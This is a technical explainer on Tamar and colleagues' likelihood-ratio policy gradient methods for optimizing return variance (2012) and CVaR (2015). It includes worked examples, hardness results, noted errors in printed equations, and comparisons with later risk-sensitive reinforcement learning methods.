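# Tamar and Mannor's policy gradient methods for variance and CVaR

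## Risk measures and the gradient method the two papers build on

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions in its environment bring more reward. Most work in the field aims to increase the average reward. However, a strategy that earns a steady modest profit can have the same average as one that usually earns a large profit and occasionally goes bankrupt, and few investors would consider the two equally good.

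Two papers from the Technion make risk part of the agent's goal. *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, ICML 2012) shows how to train an agent when the goal involves the variance of its total reward, for instance when it should earn as much as possible while keeping the variance under a limit. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, AAAI 2015) does the same for the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes. Both methods learn from sampled episodes, without a model of the environment, and extend the likelihood-ratio method, an older technique for optimizing the average total reward.

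### The gradient of the mean

At each time step of a Markov decision process, the environment is in some state s. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and it has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. A trajectory is the full list of states, actions and rewards in one episode. The return R is the sum of the rewards, and higher is better. In Tetris, the state is the board plus the falling piece, an action is a placement of the piece, and R is the final score.

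Write P(ξ) for the probability of a trajectory ξ under the current policy. The mean return is

J = Σ P(ξ) R(ξ),

where the sum runs over all possible trajectories. To improve the policy by small steps, one needs the gradient ∇J, the direction in which a change of θ raises J fastest. The return of a given trajectory doesn't depend on θ. Only its probability does, so

∇J = Σ ∇P(ξ) R(ξ) = Σ P(ξ) · (∇P(ξ) / P(ξ)) · R(ξ) = E[R z], with z = ∇ log P(ξ).

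The middle step multiplies and divides by P(ξ), and the last uses the fact that the derivative of a function's logarithm is the function's derivative divided by the function. These steps turn the gradient into an expectation, which can be estimated by averaging over samples. The quantity z is the score of the trajectory.

This looks useless at first, because P(ξ) contains the environment's transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. Written out, it is a long product:

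P(ξ) = p(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · p(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · p(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Every term with a p in it describes the environment and contains no θ, so its gradient is zero. (The same goes for any randomness in the rewards.) What remains is

z = ∇ log π(a₀|s₀) + ∇ log π(a₁|s₁) + …

and the agent can compute all of that, since it knows its own policy. The environment still affects the estimate, because it determines which trajectories turn up in the sample. But nobody has to write down its probabilities, and the 2012 paper and the 2015 paper both rely on this cancellation.

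Suppose an agent in a one-step problem takes action A with probability θ = 0.2 and gets 1, or takes action B and gets 0. Then J = θ and the true gradient is 1. The score z is 1/θ = 5 after A and −1/(1 − θ) = −1.25 after B, so R z is 5 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The average of R z equals the true gradient, but single samples are far from it.

Subtracting a constant b, called a baseline, from the return can reduce this noise. It doesn't change the estimate's average, because the probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0 and the score averages to zero. With b = 0.8, the estimate (R − b) z equals 0.2 × 5 = 1 after A and −0.8 × −1.25 = 1 after B, so the noise disappears. This never happens in real problems, but a sensible baseline usually helps. Any constant works for the gradient of the mean, but the CVaR gradient is correct only with one particular baseline.

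### Variance, Sharpe ratio, VaR and CVaR

The variance V of the return R is the average squared distance from its mean J, E[(R − J)²], which equals E[R²] − J². The Sharpe ratio, J/√V, divides the mean by the standard deviation, and mutual funds report it every year. Tamar and colleagues chose variance-based criteria in 2012 partly because practitioners already use them and seem to understand them, whereas the older alternative, an exponential utility function, requires choosing an exponent that means little to most people.

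The value at risk (VaR) and the conditional value at risk (CVaR) look only at the bad end of the distribution. Fix a tail level α, say 0.05. VaR is the α-quantile of the return, the threshold below which the worst 5% of outcomes lie. CVaR is the average return over that worst 5%:

CVaR = E[R | R ≤ VaR].

This formula is exact when the return has a continuous distribution, as Tamar and colleagues assumed in 2015. If counting the full probability of the outcome at the threshold would take the total above α, only the part needed to reach α counts.

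Three gambles show how the measures differ.

| Gamble | Mean | Variance | CVaR, α = 0.1 | VaR, α = 0.2 | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +3 or −3, equal chance | 0 | 9 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| −9 with chance 0.1, else +1 | 0 | 9 | −9 | +1 | −4 |
| +9 with chance 0.1, else −1 | 0 | 9 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Most people would call the gamble with the possible loss of 9 the dangerous one and compare the one with the possible win of 9 to a lottery ticket. Both have a variance of 9, because squaring removes the sign of each deviation. The Sharpe ratio can't distinguish them either, since it uses only the mean and the variance. CVaR at α = 0.1 distinguishes all three gambles. Tamar and colleagues made the same criticism in 2015, writing that mean-variance criteria underestimate the risk of rare but catastrophic events.

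The table also shows why the 2015 paper targets CVaR and not the simpler VaR. At α = 0.2, the gamble with the loss of 9 has the best VaR of the three, because the threshold has moved past that loss and VaR doesn't depend on the outcomes beyond it. CVaR still includes the loss and ranks that gamble last. This ranking depends on α, however. At α = 0.5, the loss of 9 is averaged with enough +1s to raise the CVaR to −1, and the ±3 gamble becomes the worst, at −3. The mathematics doesn't determine α, so whoever uses CVaR has to decide what counts as a bad outcome.

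CVaR is not the right measure for every problem either. In *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning*, Di Castro, Oren and Mannor (2019) considered a gambler who wins or loses a dollar with equal chance at each bet and must stop at zero. They defined risk as the probability of ruin within the next k bets. By that definition, a gambler with one dollar left is at high risk, yet the variance is low because the game will probably end soon. A gambler with more than k dollars cannot be ruined within k bets, but the variance is at its highest. They argued that VaR and CVaR also fit this problem poorly, which makes sense because someone with one dollar can lose only one dollar, so even the worst outcomes look mild.

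### Chance events and ignorance of the model

In all three gambles, the player knows the exact odds but still can't tell which outcome will come up. In 2012, Tamar and colleagues called this inherent uncertainty and distinguished it from parametric uncertainty, which is imperfect knowledge of the odds. A player who isn't sure whether the chance of losing 9 is 0.1 or 0.2 faces both. More data reduces parametric uncertainty but not inherent uncertainty.

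Whether individual luck or model error matters depends on the decision maker. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004), in *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, studied a mail-order firm with about 1.72 million customers. Individual luck averages out over that many customers, so the firm cared only about errors in its estimated model. Those errors were not small. The estimated future profit from a customer was $5.88 on the full data, with a standard deviation of about 5% between data segments of roughly 1.5 million transactions each. For an investor with a single portfolio, luck does not average out, because the investor gets only one draw from the distribution.

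Both Technion papers address inherent uncertainty. They define risk as the spread or the bad tail of the return in the actual environment, and leave uncertainty about the model to be reduced by learning. Separate research on robust Markov decision processes looks for the policy that does best under the worst model in some plausible set, which is no easier. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that finding the optimal policy is NP-hard in one simple version of this problem, and that gradient methods can get stuck there.

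CVaR connects the two subjects because it equals the lowest mean an adversary could produce by multiplying the probability of each outcome by at most 1/α. In the gamble with the loss of 9, at α = 0.1, the adversary can raise the probability of that loss tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, which makes the mean −9. But the adversary is only a way of rewriting the formula, so maximising CVaR in an inaccurate simulator still optimises the tail of that simulator's outcomes.

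### Why the papers settle for local optima

The standard way to solve a known Markov decision process is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the episode and finds the best action in each state, taking the later choices as settled. Sobel (1982), in *The variance of discounted Markov decision processes*, derived formulae for the variance of the return and discussed the obstacles to using them in algorithms that trade the mean against the standard deviation. Variance is hard to optimize with dynamic programming because the best action on one branch of the episode can depend on the returns on other branches, which that action cannot affect.

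Suppose a fair coin sends the agent to a left room, where it gets nothing, or to a right room, where it can take a reward of 1 or decline it. The goal is to maximise J − 4V, the mean total reward minus four times its variance. Within the right room, taking the 1 is better because it is a sure gain with no variance. Over the whole episode, however, taking it gives a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of −0.5, while declining it scores 0. The best action in the right room depends on what happens in the left one, so it can't be found by reasoning backward from the right room alone. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) also points out that a decision maker who has had unexpectedly large early rewards may deliberately seek losses afterwards to keep the variance down.

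They also proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a fully known decision process has a policy with mean at least λ and variance at most v, so any replacement for dynamic programming is unlikely to be fast in general. The proof uses a version of subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether a given set of positive integers can be split into two groups with equal sums. In the decision process they construct, the episode ends immediately with return 0 half the time. Otherwise the agent passes through one state per integer, and at each it either gains or loses that integer. Since the return is sometimes 0, zero variance requires that it always be 0, so the gains must cancel the losses exactly. The agent can do this with 2, 3 and 5 by gaining 5 and losing 2 and 3, but not with 3, 4 and 5, because no group sums to 6, half the total. Any method that could always tell whether a zero-variance policy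 exists would therefore solve this version of subset-sum, which is known to be NP-hard.

If the rewards are small integers and the model is known, algorithms by Mannor and Tsitsiklis can approximate the best trade-off between mean and variance in reasonable time, provided that the policy may take past reward into account. For policies that see only the time and the current state, the problem stays hard even with small integer rewards. *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem* (Piribauer, Sankur and Baier, 2022) later proved a stronger hardness result for episodes that run until they reach a target state. It showed that deciding whether the mean minus a multiple of the variance can reach a given value is EXPTIME-hard. EXPTIME-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unconditionally, while NP-hardness does so only if P differs from NP.

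A small example from the 2012 paper gives a feel for the geometry behind this. The agent acts twice and each time receives +1 or −1. It picks +1 with probability θ₁ at the first step and θ₂ at the second, so

J = 2(θ₁ + θ₂) − 2 and V = 4θ₁(1 − θ₁) + 4θ₂(1 − θ₂).

The deterministic policies give means of −2, 0 and 2 with zero variance. A mean of 1 requires θ₁ + θ₂ = 1.5, and the least variance available is then 1, at θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.5. No other kind of policy has a lower variance at this mean. The return is always −2, 0 or 2, so R² is never less than 2R, which makes E[R²] at least 2 and the variance at least 2 − 1 = 1. The set of attainable pairs (J, V) is therefore not convex, because it contains (0, 0) and (2, 0) but not their midpoint, (1, 0).

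In the same example, a method that climbs J − V by small steps can end at a poor policy. The derivative with respect to θ₁ is 8θ₁ − 2, which is negative when θ₁ is below 0.25 because extra probability on the good action then adds variance faster than it adds mean. The same holds for θ₂. An agent that starts with both at 0.2 will therefore push both down to 0 and finish with a guaranteed return of −2, although a guaranteed return of +2 was available. Without the variance term, both derivatives are 2 everywhere, and the agent climbs to the top from any starting point. This contrast holds more widely, and according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), REINFORCE, the basic algorithm built on the likelihood-ratio gradient of the mean, converges to a globally optimal policy when the policy has a separate entry for every state and action.

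Tamar and colleagues called the hardness results "somewhat discouraging" in 2012 and chose to optimise locally. They proved that their algorithm for the variance-constrained problem converges to a local optimum, and the 2015 paper has a similar theorem for CVaR. The two-step example shows that this guarantee is modest, but methods that know the full model haven't done much better. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the mean inside the variance with a fixed guess. Once the state includes the reward so far, this turns the task into an ordinary decision process that dynamic programming can solve. They then updated the guess and repeated. Their procedure is also guaranteed only to reach a local optimum unless an extra condition holds. In their experiments it found the global optimum for portfolio selection and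 queueing control, but only local optima for inventory management.

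## Estimating the gradient of the variance

To reach even a local optimum by gradient ascent, an agent needs the gradient of the variance of its return with respect to θ. In 2012, Tamar and colleagues derived this gradient for a known environment and then showed how to estimate it from sampled episodes.

### When the model is known

In their setting, an episode starts in a particular state x* and ends when the agent comes back to it. Let J(x) and V(x) be the mean and variance of the reward that an agent in state x collects before the episode ends. The mean obeys a familiar recursion: J(x) is the reward in x plus the average of J at the next state, where a return to x* counts as 0. Proposition 3.1 of the paper gives the variance a recursion of the same shape:

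V(x) = ρ(x) + Σ P(y|x) V(y), with ρ(x) = Σ P(y|x) J(y)² − (Σ P(y|x) J(y))².

All the sums leave out x*. The term ρ(x) is the variance of J at the next state, so it measures how much variance the next transition contributes. The other term is the average variance that remains after that transition. The reward in x adds no variance, because in the paper it depends only on x.

A two-state chain is enough to check this. In x* the agent gets a reward of 0, then moves to state 1 with probability 0.5; otherwise the episode ends. In state 1 it gets a reward of 1, then stays there with probability 0.5; otherwise the episode ends. The means are J(1) = 1 + 0.5 J(1) = 2 and J(x*) = 0.5 × 2 = 1. In both states ρ is 0.5 × 2² − 1² = 1, so V(1) = 1 + 0.5 V(1) = 2 and V(x*) = 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.

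A direct calculation gives the same result. The reward collected from state 1 has the same distribution as the number of fair coin tosses up to and including the first head, with mean 2, variance 2 and mean square 6. Only half of all episodes reach state 1, so E[R] = 1, E[R²] = 3 and V = 3 − 1² = 2.

Differentiating both recursions with respect to θ gives exact gradients, but requires solving one linear equation per state. This is practical for small problems but not for Tetris, which has too many possible boards.

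### From sampled episodes

The likelihood-ratio method works just as well with R² in place of R, so ∇E[R²] = E[R² z]. Since V = E[R²] − J², the chain rule gives

∇V = E[R² z] − 2J∇J.

Suppose a one-step problem offers a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky action that gives a reward of 3 or 0 with equal probability. The policy takes the risky action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is the logit of that action. At θ = 0, each action has probability 0.5, and the score z is 0.5 after the risky action and −0.5 after the safe one.

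| Outcome | Probability | R | z | R z | R² z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Risky, pays 3 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Risky, pays 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

Here J = 1.25 and ∇J = 0.125. The mean of R² is 2.75, so V = 2.75 − 1.25² = 1.1875. The gradient of that mean is 0.875, so the gradient of the variance is 0.875 − 2 × 1.25 × 0.125 = 0.5625.

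The product J∇J is hard to estimate from a single trajectory. R estimates J and R z estimates ∇J, both without bias, but their product, R² z, averages 0.875 when the true value is 0.156. Both estimates depend on the same random return, so the average of their product isn't the product of their averages. An agent that made this mistake would estimate ∇V as R² z − 2R² z = −R² z and conclude that gambling more reduces the variance. Double sampling solves the problem by using two independent trajectories, one to estimate J and the other to estimate ∇J.

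### Two speeds

Tamar and colleagues needed only one new trajectory per update, because their algorithm keeps running estimates J̃ and Ṽ from earlier episodes. J̃ doesn't depend on the randomness of the current episode, so J̃ R z has the right average, provided that J̃ is close to the current J. But J̃ can lag behind J, since it comes partly from older policies. To prevent this, the algorithm updates J̃ and Ṽ with a larger step size than θ, and makes the ratio of θ's step size to theirs shrink to zero. Eventually, the policy barely changes in the time the estimates take to adjust.

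The algorithm handles the constraint V ≤ c with a penalty. It maximises J − λ g(V − c), where g(x) = max(0, x)², so the penalty is zero below the cap and grows quadratically above it. After each episode, with fast step size η and slow step size β, the updates are

J̃ ← J̃ + η (R − J̃)

Ṽ ← Ṽ + η (R² − J̃² − Ṽ)

θ ← θ + β (R − λ g′(Ṽ − c)(R² − 2J̃R)) z.

In the example with a cap of 1, the variance exceeds the cap by 0.1875, so g′ is twice that, 0.375. The penalty contributes −λ × 0.375 × 0.5625, or about −0.21λ, to the gradient for θ, and the mean contributes 0.125. The update therefore lowers θ, making the agent more cautious, if λ is above roughly 0.6. With any finite λ, the variance settles slightly above a binding cap, where the two terms cancel. The paper's remedy is to solve the problem for one λ, raise λ, and start again from the previous solution.

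For the Sharpe ratio there is no cap. The quotient rule gives ∇(J/√V) = (∇J − (J/2V)∇V)/√V, and the update becomes

θ ← θ + (β/√Ṽ) (R − (J̃R² − 2J̃²R)/(2Ṽ)) z.

Under the conditions of Theorem 4.3, the constrained algorithm with a fixed λ converges with probability 1 to a local optimum of the penalised objective. Both step sizes must sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. For example, η = k^(−0.6) and β = 1/k after k episodes meet this requirement. Every policy must also keep visiting every state, J and V must be bounded, and the objective must have bounded second derivatives and only countably many local optima. Neural networks typically violate the last condition, because continuous families of weights produce the same policy. The theorem does not establish how many episodes convergence takes.

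### A missing factor in update (13)

The update for θ given above under the constraint differs from equation (13) in the paper, which has R² − 2J̃ where it should have R² − 2J̃R. The score averages to zero, so subtracting 2J̃ has no effect on average, and the printed rule follows the gradient of E[R²] instead of the gradient of the variance. In the example, the gradient of E[R²] is 0.875 and the gradient of the variance is 0.5625.

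This is almost certainly a slip, because Lemma 4.2 of the same paper states the correct gradient and the Sharpe ratio update, equation (14), contains the factor. But anyone who codes (13) as printed gets an algorithm that penalises large returns whether or not they vary. Suppose the safe action's reward is 3 instead of 1, so that the risky action can never return more. Choosing the safe action more often then raises the mean and lowers the variance (the gradient of V in the safe action's logit is −0.5625). It also raises E[R²], with a gradient of 1.125, so the printed penalty would push the agent towards the risky action.

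### The portfolio experiment

Tamar and colleagues tried the method on a simulated investor with two kinds of asset. The liquid asset pays a fixed interest rate and can be sold at any time. The non-liquid asset pays an interest rate that switches randomly between a high and a low value, locks up the money for a fixed number of steps, and sometimes defaults. At each step the investor either puts a fixed fraction of the total cash into the non-liquid asset or does nothing. The reward is the logarithm of the investment return, because logarithms of returns add up over time.

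They trained one policy for the mean alone, one for the mean with the variance capped at 20, and one for the Sharpe ratio. As expected, the first took more risk and earned more than the second. The Sharpe policy almost never bought the non-liquid asset. The simulation was small, used a market model they call rather simplistic, and included no competing algorithm. It shows that the updates can produce sensible differences between policies, but not how well the updates would work on a harder problem.

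The paper called the Sharpe result an interesting phenomenon that deserved more research. The formula explains much of it, because the ratio J/√V grows without limit as the variance approaches zero if the mean stays positive. In the example with the safe payment of 1, the Sharpe ratio is 1.15 when the agent gambles half the time, 2.1 when it gambles one time in ten and 6.4 when it gambles one time in a hundred. Even if the safe action paid only 0.01, the ratio would have no upper limit near p = 0, so the best policy by this measure would give up a mean of 1.5 for a mean of 0.01. The liquid asset corresponds to the safe action, and the investor's policy had a built-in minimum probability of buying the other asset to keep the variance above zero.

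### Removing the second speed

An algorithm with two speeds has two step-size schedules to tune. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *A Block Coordinate Ascent Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization*, argued that this is a real burden in practice, and they objected that the convergence guarantee holds only in the limit. Their alternative starts from the identity J² = max over y of (2yJ − y²), which replaces the square of an expectation with something linear in it. Maximising J − λV then amounts to maximising

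2y(J + 1/(2λ)) − y² − E[R²]

over both θ and an extra number y. For a fixed y, the gradient in θ is the average of (2yR − R²) z, which one trajectory can estimate. The algorithm alternates between a step in y and a step in θ.

The best y is J + 1/(2λ). Substituting it turns (2yR − R²) z into (R − λ(R² − 2JR)) z / λ, which is the 2012 step with the missing factor restored and a plain variance penalty instead of the capped one. The new algorithm therefore moves θ in much the same way as the old one, and y is a running estimate of the mean plus a constant. But the updates to θ and y now ascend the same objective, so Liu and colleagues could prove that after N episodes the expected squared gradient is at most of order 1/√N. The bound assumes constant step sizes and an iterate picked at random from the run, whereas their experiments used shrinking step sizes and the last iterate.

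They reran the portfolio problem and added two others, choosing λ for each algorithm by grid search. Each cell gives the mean return and its standard deviation.

| Method | Portfolio | American-style option | Optimal stopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | 29.754 / 0.325 | 0.2478 / 0.00482 | −1.4767 / 0.00456 |
| Tamar and colleagues | 28.575 / 0.857 | 0.2240 / 0.00694 | −2.8553 / 0.00415 |
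| Policy gradient, mean only | 29.170 / 1.177 | 0.2477 / 0.00922 | −1.4769 / 0.00754 |

The 2012 method has the lowest mean in all three problems, and its only advantage is a slightly smaller spread in optimal stopping. However, the policy gradient that maximises only the mean has a lower mean in the portfolio problem than the risk-averse method of Liu and colleagues. It can't have found the policy with the highest mean, so the table partly measures how well each algorithm happened to optimise.

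Liu and colleagues also wrote that double sampling requires a simulator that can draw two next states from the same state and action. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023) disagreed in *An Alternative to Variance*. An agent that can run several episodes before each update can estimate J from half of them and ∇J from the other half.

### Squared returns and the scale of rewards

Luo and colleagues object mainly that the R² in the gradient makes the gradient sensitive to the size of the returns. Shrinking all rewards doesn't help by itself. Multiplying them by 0.1 multiplies the mean by 0.1 but the variance by 0.01, so the same λ now describes a different trade-off. Making λ ten times larger compensates for this, but it only restores the original problem in different units.

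Adding a constant to the returns harms the estimate more. In the example, the sampled values of (R² − 2JR) z are 0.75, 0.75 and 0, with an expected value of 0.5625. Adding 20 to every payment leaves the variance and its gradient unchanged, but the sampled values become about +226, −224 and −225, and the agent has to estimate the same 0.5625 from them.

Adding J² to the bracket, which gives (R − J)² z, fixes this part of the problem. The average is still ∇V because the score averages to zero, and the sampled values lie between −0.03 and 1.53 whatever constant the environment adds. Luo and colleagues write the gradient without this correction. Even with it, the return of an agent that reaches a goal only some of the time really does vary, and a larger goal reward makes it vary more. A variance penalty can then teach the agent to avoid the goal altogether, which is the same kind of trap as in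 the earlier two-step example.

Luo and colleagues proposed replacing the variance with the Gini deviation, half the average absolute difference between two independent returns, ½E|R − R′|. The variance is half the average squared difference, so it grows with the square of the rewards, while the Gini deviation grows only in proportion to them. They derived the Gini deviation's gradient using the quantiles of the return. Up to terms that average to zero, the gradient equals E[|R − R′| z], where z is the score of the trajectory that produced R.

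The Gini deviation still doesn't depend on whether a surprise is good or bad. Of the three gambles with variance 9 in the previous section, the even bet on ±3 has a Gini deviation of 1.5, while the rare loss of 9 and the rare win of 9 both have 0.9. By this measure, the rare loss is exactly as risky as the rare win, and both are less risky than the even bet.

Their first test was a maze on a 6 × 6 grid. Each move gives a reward of −1, except that one cell on the short route gives −15, −1 or 13 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The average reward in that cell is also −1, so only a risk-averse agent has a reason to take the longer, safe route. The variance method with double sampling did well when the goal reward was 20. It stopped reaching the goal when the reward was 40, even though the variance of the safe route was still zero. The Gini method learned the safe route in both cases, while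 the 2012 algorithm did not reach the goal in either.

In the second test, LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft earns 100 for landing. Landing on the right half of the ground added noise with a standard deviation of 90. None of the methods based on the variance of the return learned to land properly. The Gini method earned about as much as a risk-neutral agent and landed on the left more often. In three simulated robot tasks, it also earned more than the variance-based methods and spent less time in the noisy region. All results are averages over 10 random seeds.

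The comparison with the 2012 algorithm is unfair. In the maze and in LunarLander, that algorithm updated after every episode and had no learned baseline, whereas the Gini method had one and collected 50 or 30 episodes per update. Luo and colleagues also say they followed the original paper strictly. If that included update (13) as printed, their version penalised E[R²]. The variance method with double sampling used the same batch sizes and the same kind of baseline as the Gini method, so its failure at a goal reward of 40 is better evidence.

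### Nine measures compared

*Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison of nine measures of spread, all with the same learning algorithm, in a maze with four kinds of noise, LunarLander and two robot tasks. The variance and the semi-variance, which counts only deviations below the mean, had by far the noisiest gradients, and agents trained with them failed to learn reasonable policies. The Gini deviation and the CVaR deviation, which measures how far the average of the worst outcomes (the CVaR) falls below the mean, were the most consistent. In LunarLander, agents trained with either of these, or with the mean absolute deviation or the semi-standard deviation, landed on the safe side more than 80% of the time.

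Some of the findings favour variance. Its gradient estimate is unbiased with double sampling, while the estimate for the CVaR deviation is biased because it relies on an estimated quantile. The gradient of the standard deviation is ∇V divided by 2√V. Agents trained with the standard deviation learned the safe route in the maze when the noise was Gaussian or close to it, but did worse with other noise. In LunarLander, they chose the safe side less than 60% of the time.

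The choice of λ also disadvantaged the variance penalty. In LunarLander, the noise had a standard deviation of 100, so its variance was 10,000, and the smallest λ in the search was 0.2. An agent that always landed on the right would therefore incur a penalty of at least 2,000, against a reward of 100 for landing. With the standard deviation, the same λ gives a penalty of about 20. In the maze, the λ selected for the variance was 0.1, the lowest value tried. Units also explain part of the gap in gradient noise, because at a standard deviation of 20 the gradient of the variance is 40 times that of the standard deviation. The experiments show that a variance penalty is hard to tune, but they did not test it with a λ a hundred times smaller.

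Variance penalties have worked in actor-critic methods, which learn a second function that predicts future returns and so don't have to rely on the total return of each episode. Jain, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, learned the variance directly by a recursion from step to step. In a grid world with a goal reward of 50, their agent matched the mean return of a risk-neutral agent with clearly lower variance over 100 runs, but in simulated robot tasks its mean return was slightly lower. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, used the exponential utility that Tamar and colleagues had set aside in 2012. For a small exponent β, their objective is approximately J + (β/2)V, so a negative β penalizes variance. Much of their work is on keeping the exponentials from overflowing.

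## Estimating the gradient of CVaR

In 2015, Tamar and colleagues replaced the variance with CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, and derived a formula for its gradient.

### Why earlier methods did not fit

Much of the earlier work on CVaR came from finance, where buying more of a stock changes how much an investor loses in a crash but not how likely the crash is. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a technique that calculates a portfolio's VaR and optimises its CVaR at the same time. Hong and Liu (2009), in *Simulating Sensitivities of Conditional Value at Risk*, also relied on the probabilities staying fixed. In one of their examples, an investor holds θ shares that lose X each, and other assets that lose Y, for a total loss of θX + Y. The gradient of CVaR is then the average of the loss's derivative over the worst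 outcomes. Since that derivative is X, the gradient is the average of X in those outcomes.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, θ affects only how likely each trajectory is. The derivative that Hong and Liu average is therefore zero for every trajectory, so their formula would give a gradient of zero for every policy.

A few methods existed for sequential problems, but Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) explained in *Policy Gradients Beyond Expectations*, an early version of the 2015 paper, why none suited a problem like Tetris. One required the system to be linearly controllable, which Tetris is not. Another estimated the whole distribution of returns from every state, and a third used dynamic programming that worked only on small problems.

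### Deriving the formula

Let f(r) be the probability density of the return under the current policy, and let v be its VaR. All the integrals below run over returns up to v. The tail has probability α, and CVaR is the average return within it:

∫ f(r) dr = α and CVaR = (1/α) ∫ r f(r) dr.

A change in θ affects the second integral in two ways. It changes the density inside the tail, and it moves the endpoint v. Leibniz's rule for differentiating an integral gives one term for each:

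α ∇CVaR = ∫ r ∇f(r) dr + v f(v) ∇v.

The last term is a nuisance, because both the density at the threshold and the movement of the threshold are hard to estimate. But the tail's probability stays at α whatever the policy, so the derivative of the first integral must be zero:

0 = ∫ ∇f(r) dr + f(v) ∇v.

Multiplying this equation by v and subtracting it from the previous one removes the nuisance term:

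α ∇CVaR = ∫ (r − v) ∇f(r) dr.

Writing ∇f as f ∇ log f, as in the likelihood-ratio method, turns the integral into an average over the tail:

∇CVaR = E[(R − v) ∇ log f(R) | R ≤ v].

An agent can't use this version, since it doesn't know the density of its own return. The main result of Tamar and colleagues is that the trajectory's score z can take the place of ∇ log f(R):

∇CVaR = E[(R − VaR) z | R ≤ VaR].

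The proof follows the same steps but needs a multidimensional version of Leibniz's rule, because the tail is now a region in the space of trajectories.

The envelope theorem gives the same formula more quickly. CVaR equals the maximum over y of y − E[max(0, y − R)]/α, attained at y = VaR. At the maximum, a small change in y has no first-order effect, so one can hold y at the VaR and differentiate only the probabilities. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this argument for a constraint on CVaR.

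### Why the baseline must be the VaR

For the gradient of the mean, any constant baseline works because the score averages to zero over all trajectories. Over the tail alone it usually doesn't. With some other baseline b, the formula gives

∇CVaR + (VaR − b) E[z | R ≤ VaR],

and the extra term is zero only if b is the VaR or the score happens to average to zero in the tail.

Suppose the return is normal with mean θ and variance 1, and α = 0.5. The VaR is then θ and the CVaR is θ − √(2/π), or about θ − 0.8, so the true gradient is 1. The score is R − θ. With the VaR as the baseline, the formula gives the average of (R − θ)² over the lower half of the distribution, which is indeed 1. Without a baseline, it gives

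E[R (R − θ) | R ≤ θ] = 1 − √(2/π) θ,

which is negative once θ exceeds about 1.25. At θ = 10 it is about −7. Nearly all the bad outcomes there are still positive numbers, so an agent without the baseline treats them as successes and makes them more likely. It would settle at θ = 1.25, although the CVaR keeps rising with θ. With the baseline, every tail trajectory has a negative weight, and the agent makes all of them less likely.

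The example comes from the paper's appendix, which prints the extra term with the opposite sign, as 1 + √(2/π) θ, and so places the failure at θ below −1.25. The error in the gradient estimate is unbounded with either sign, but a reader of the appendix could wrongly conclude that only negative returns cause trouble, when in this example the danger is a high positive return. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) repeats the general warning that the bias may be unbounded unless the baseline is a consistent estimate of the α-quantile. This rules out the average return, the usual baseline for the gradient of the mean.

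### The GCVaR estimator

GCVaR, the sampling version of the formula, takes a batch of N trajectories from the current policy. It sorts them by return and uses the ⌈αN⌉-th worst return as the threshold ṽ, where ⌈αN⌉ is αN rounded up. The estimate is

(1/(αN)) Σ (R − ṽ) z,

summed over the trajectories with returns of ṽ or less. The agent then adds a small multiple of this estimate to θ.

If ten trajectories have returns 2, 5, 7, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15 and 30, and α = 0.2, then αN = 2 and the threshold is the second-worst return, 5. The trajectory that returned 2 is 3 below the threshold, so its weight is −3/2. The one that returned 5 is at the threshold, so its weight is zero. The estimate therefore depends on the score of only the worst trajectory, multiplied by −1.5. With α = 0.1, the threshold would be the worst return, and the estimate would be zero whatever the returns were.

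GCVaR recomputes the threshold from a new batch at every update, so it doesn't need the fast and slow step sizes of the 2012 algorithm. A running estimate would also work. *Estimation, Sensitivity Analysis, and Optimization of Distortion Risk Measures via Simulation* (2026) tracks the quantile from one iteration to the next. Its algorithm also has to track the quantile's gradient for VaR, but not for CVaR, where the term with ∇v cancels.

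### Bias and convergence

A quantile of a finite sample is a biased estimate of the true quantile, so GCVaR is biased too. Tamar and colleagues proved that the bias is at most of order N^(−1/2). The bound comes mainly from the error in the threshold ṽ. Any error in ṽ changes the weight of every tail trajectory by the same amount, and that error typically shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2).

The actual bias can be much smaller. When the return is normal with mean θ, the true gradient is 1 at every α, and each non-zero term in the sum has an expected value of 1. If αN is a whole number, there are αN − 1 such terms, but the formula divides by αN, so the average estimate is 1 − 1/(αN). For the batch of ten, the average estimate is half the true gradient. It still has the correct sign, and dividing by αN − 1 would remove the bias in this example.

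The convergence proof requires the bias to shrink fast enough that its total effect on θ stays finite. Suppose update i has a step size of 1/i. The total effect of a constant bias would then be infinite, because the sum of 1/i diverges. If the batch size grows as (log i)⁴, the bound on the bias falls as 1/(log i)², and the sum of 1/(i (log i)²) is finite. This growth is slow. Up to a constant factor, the batch size is about 450 trajectories at update 100, 7,200 at update 10,000 and 36,000 at update one million.

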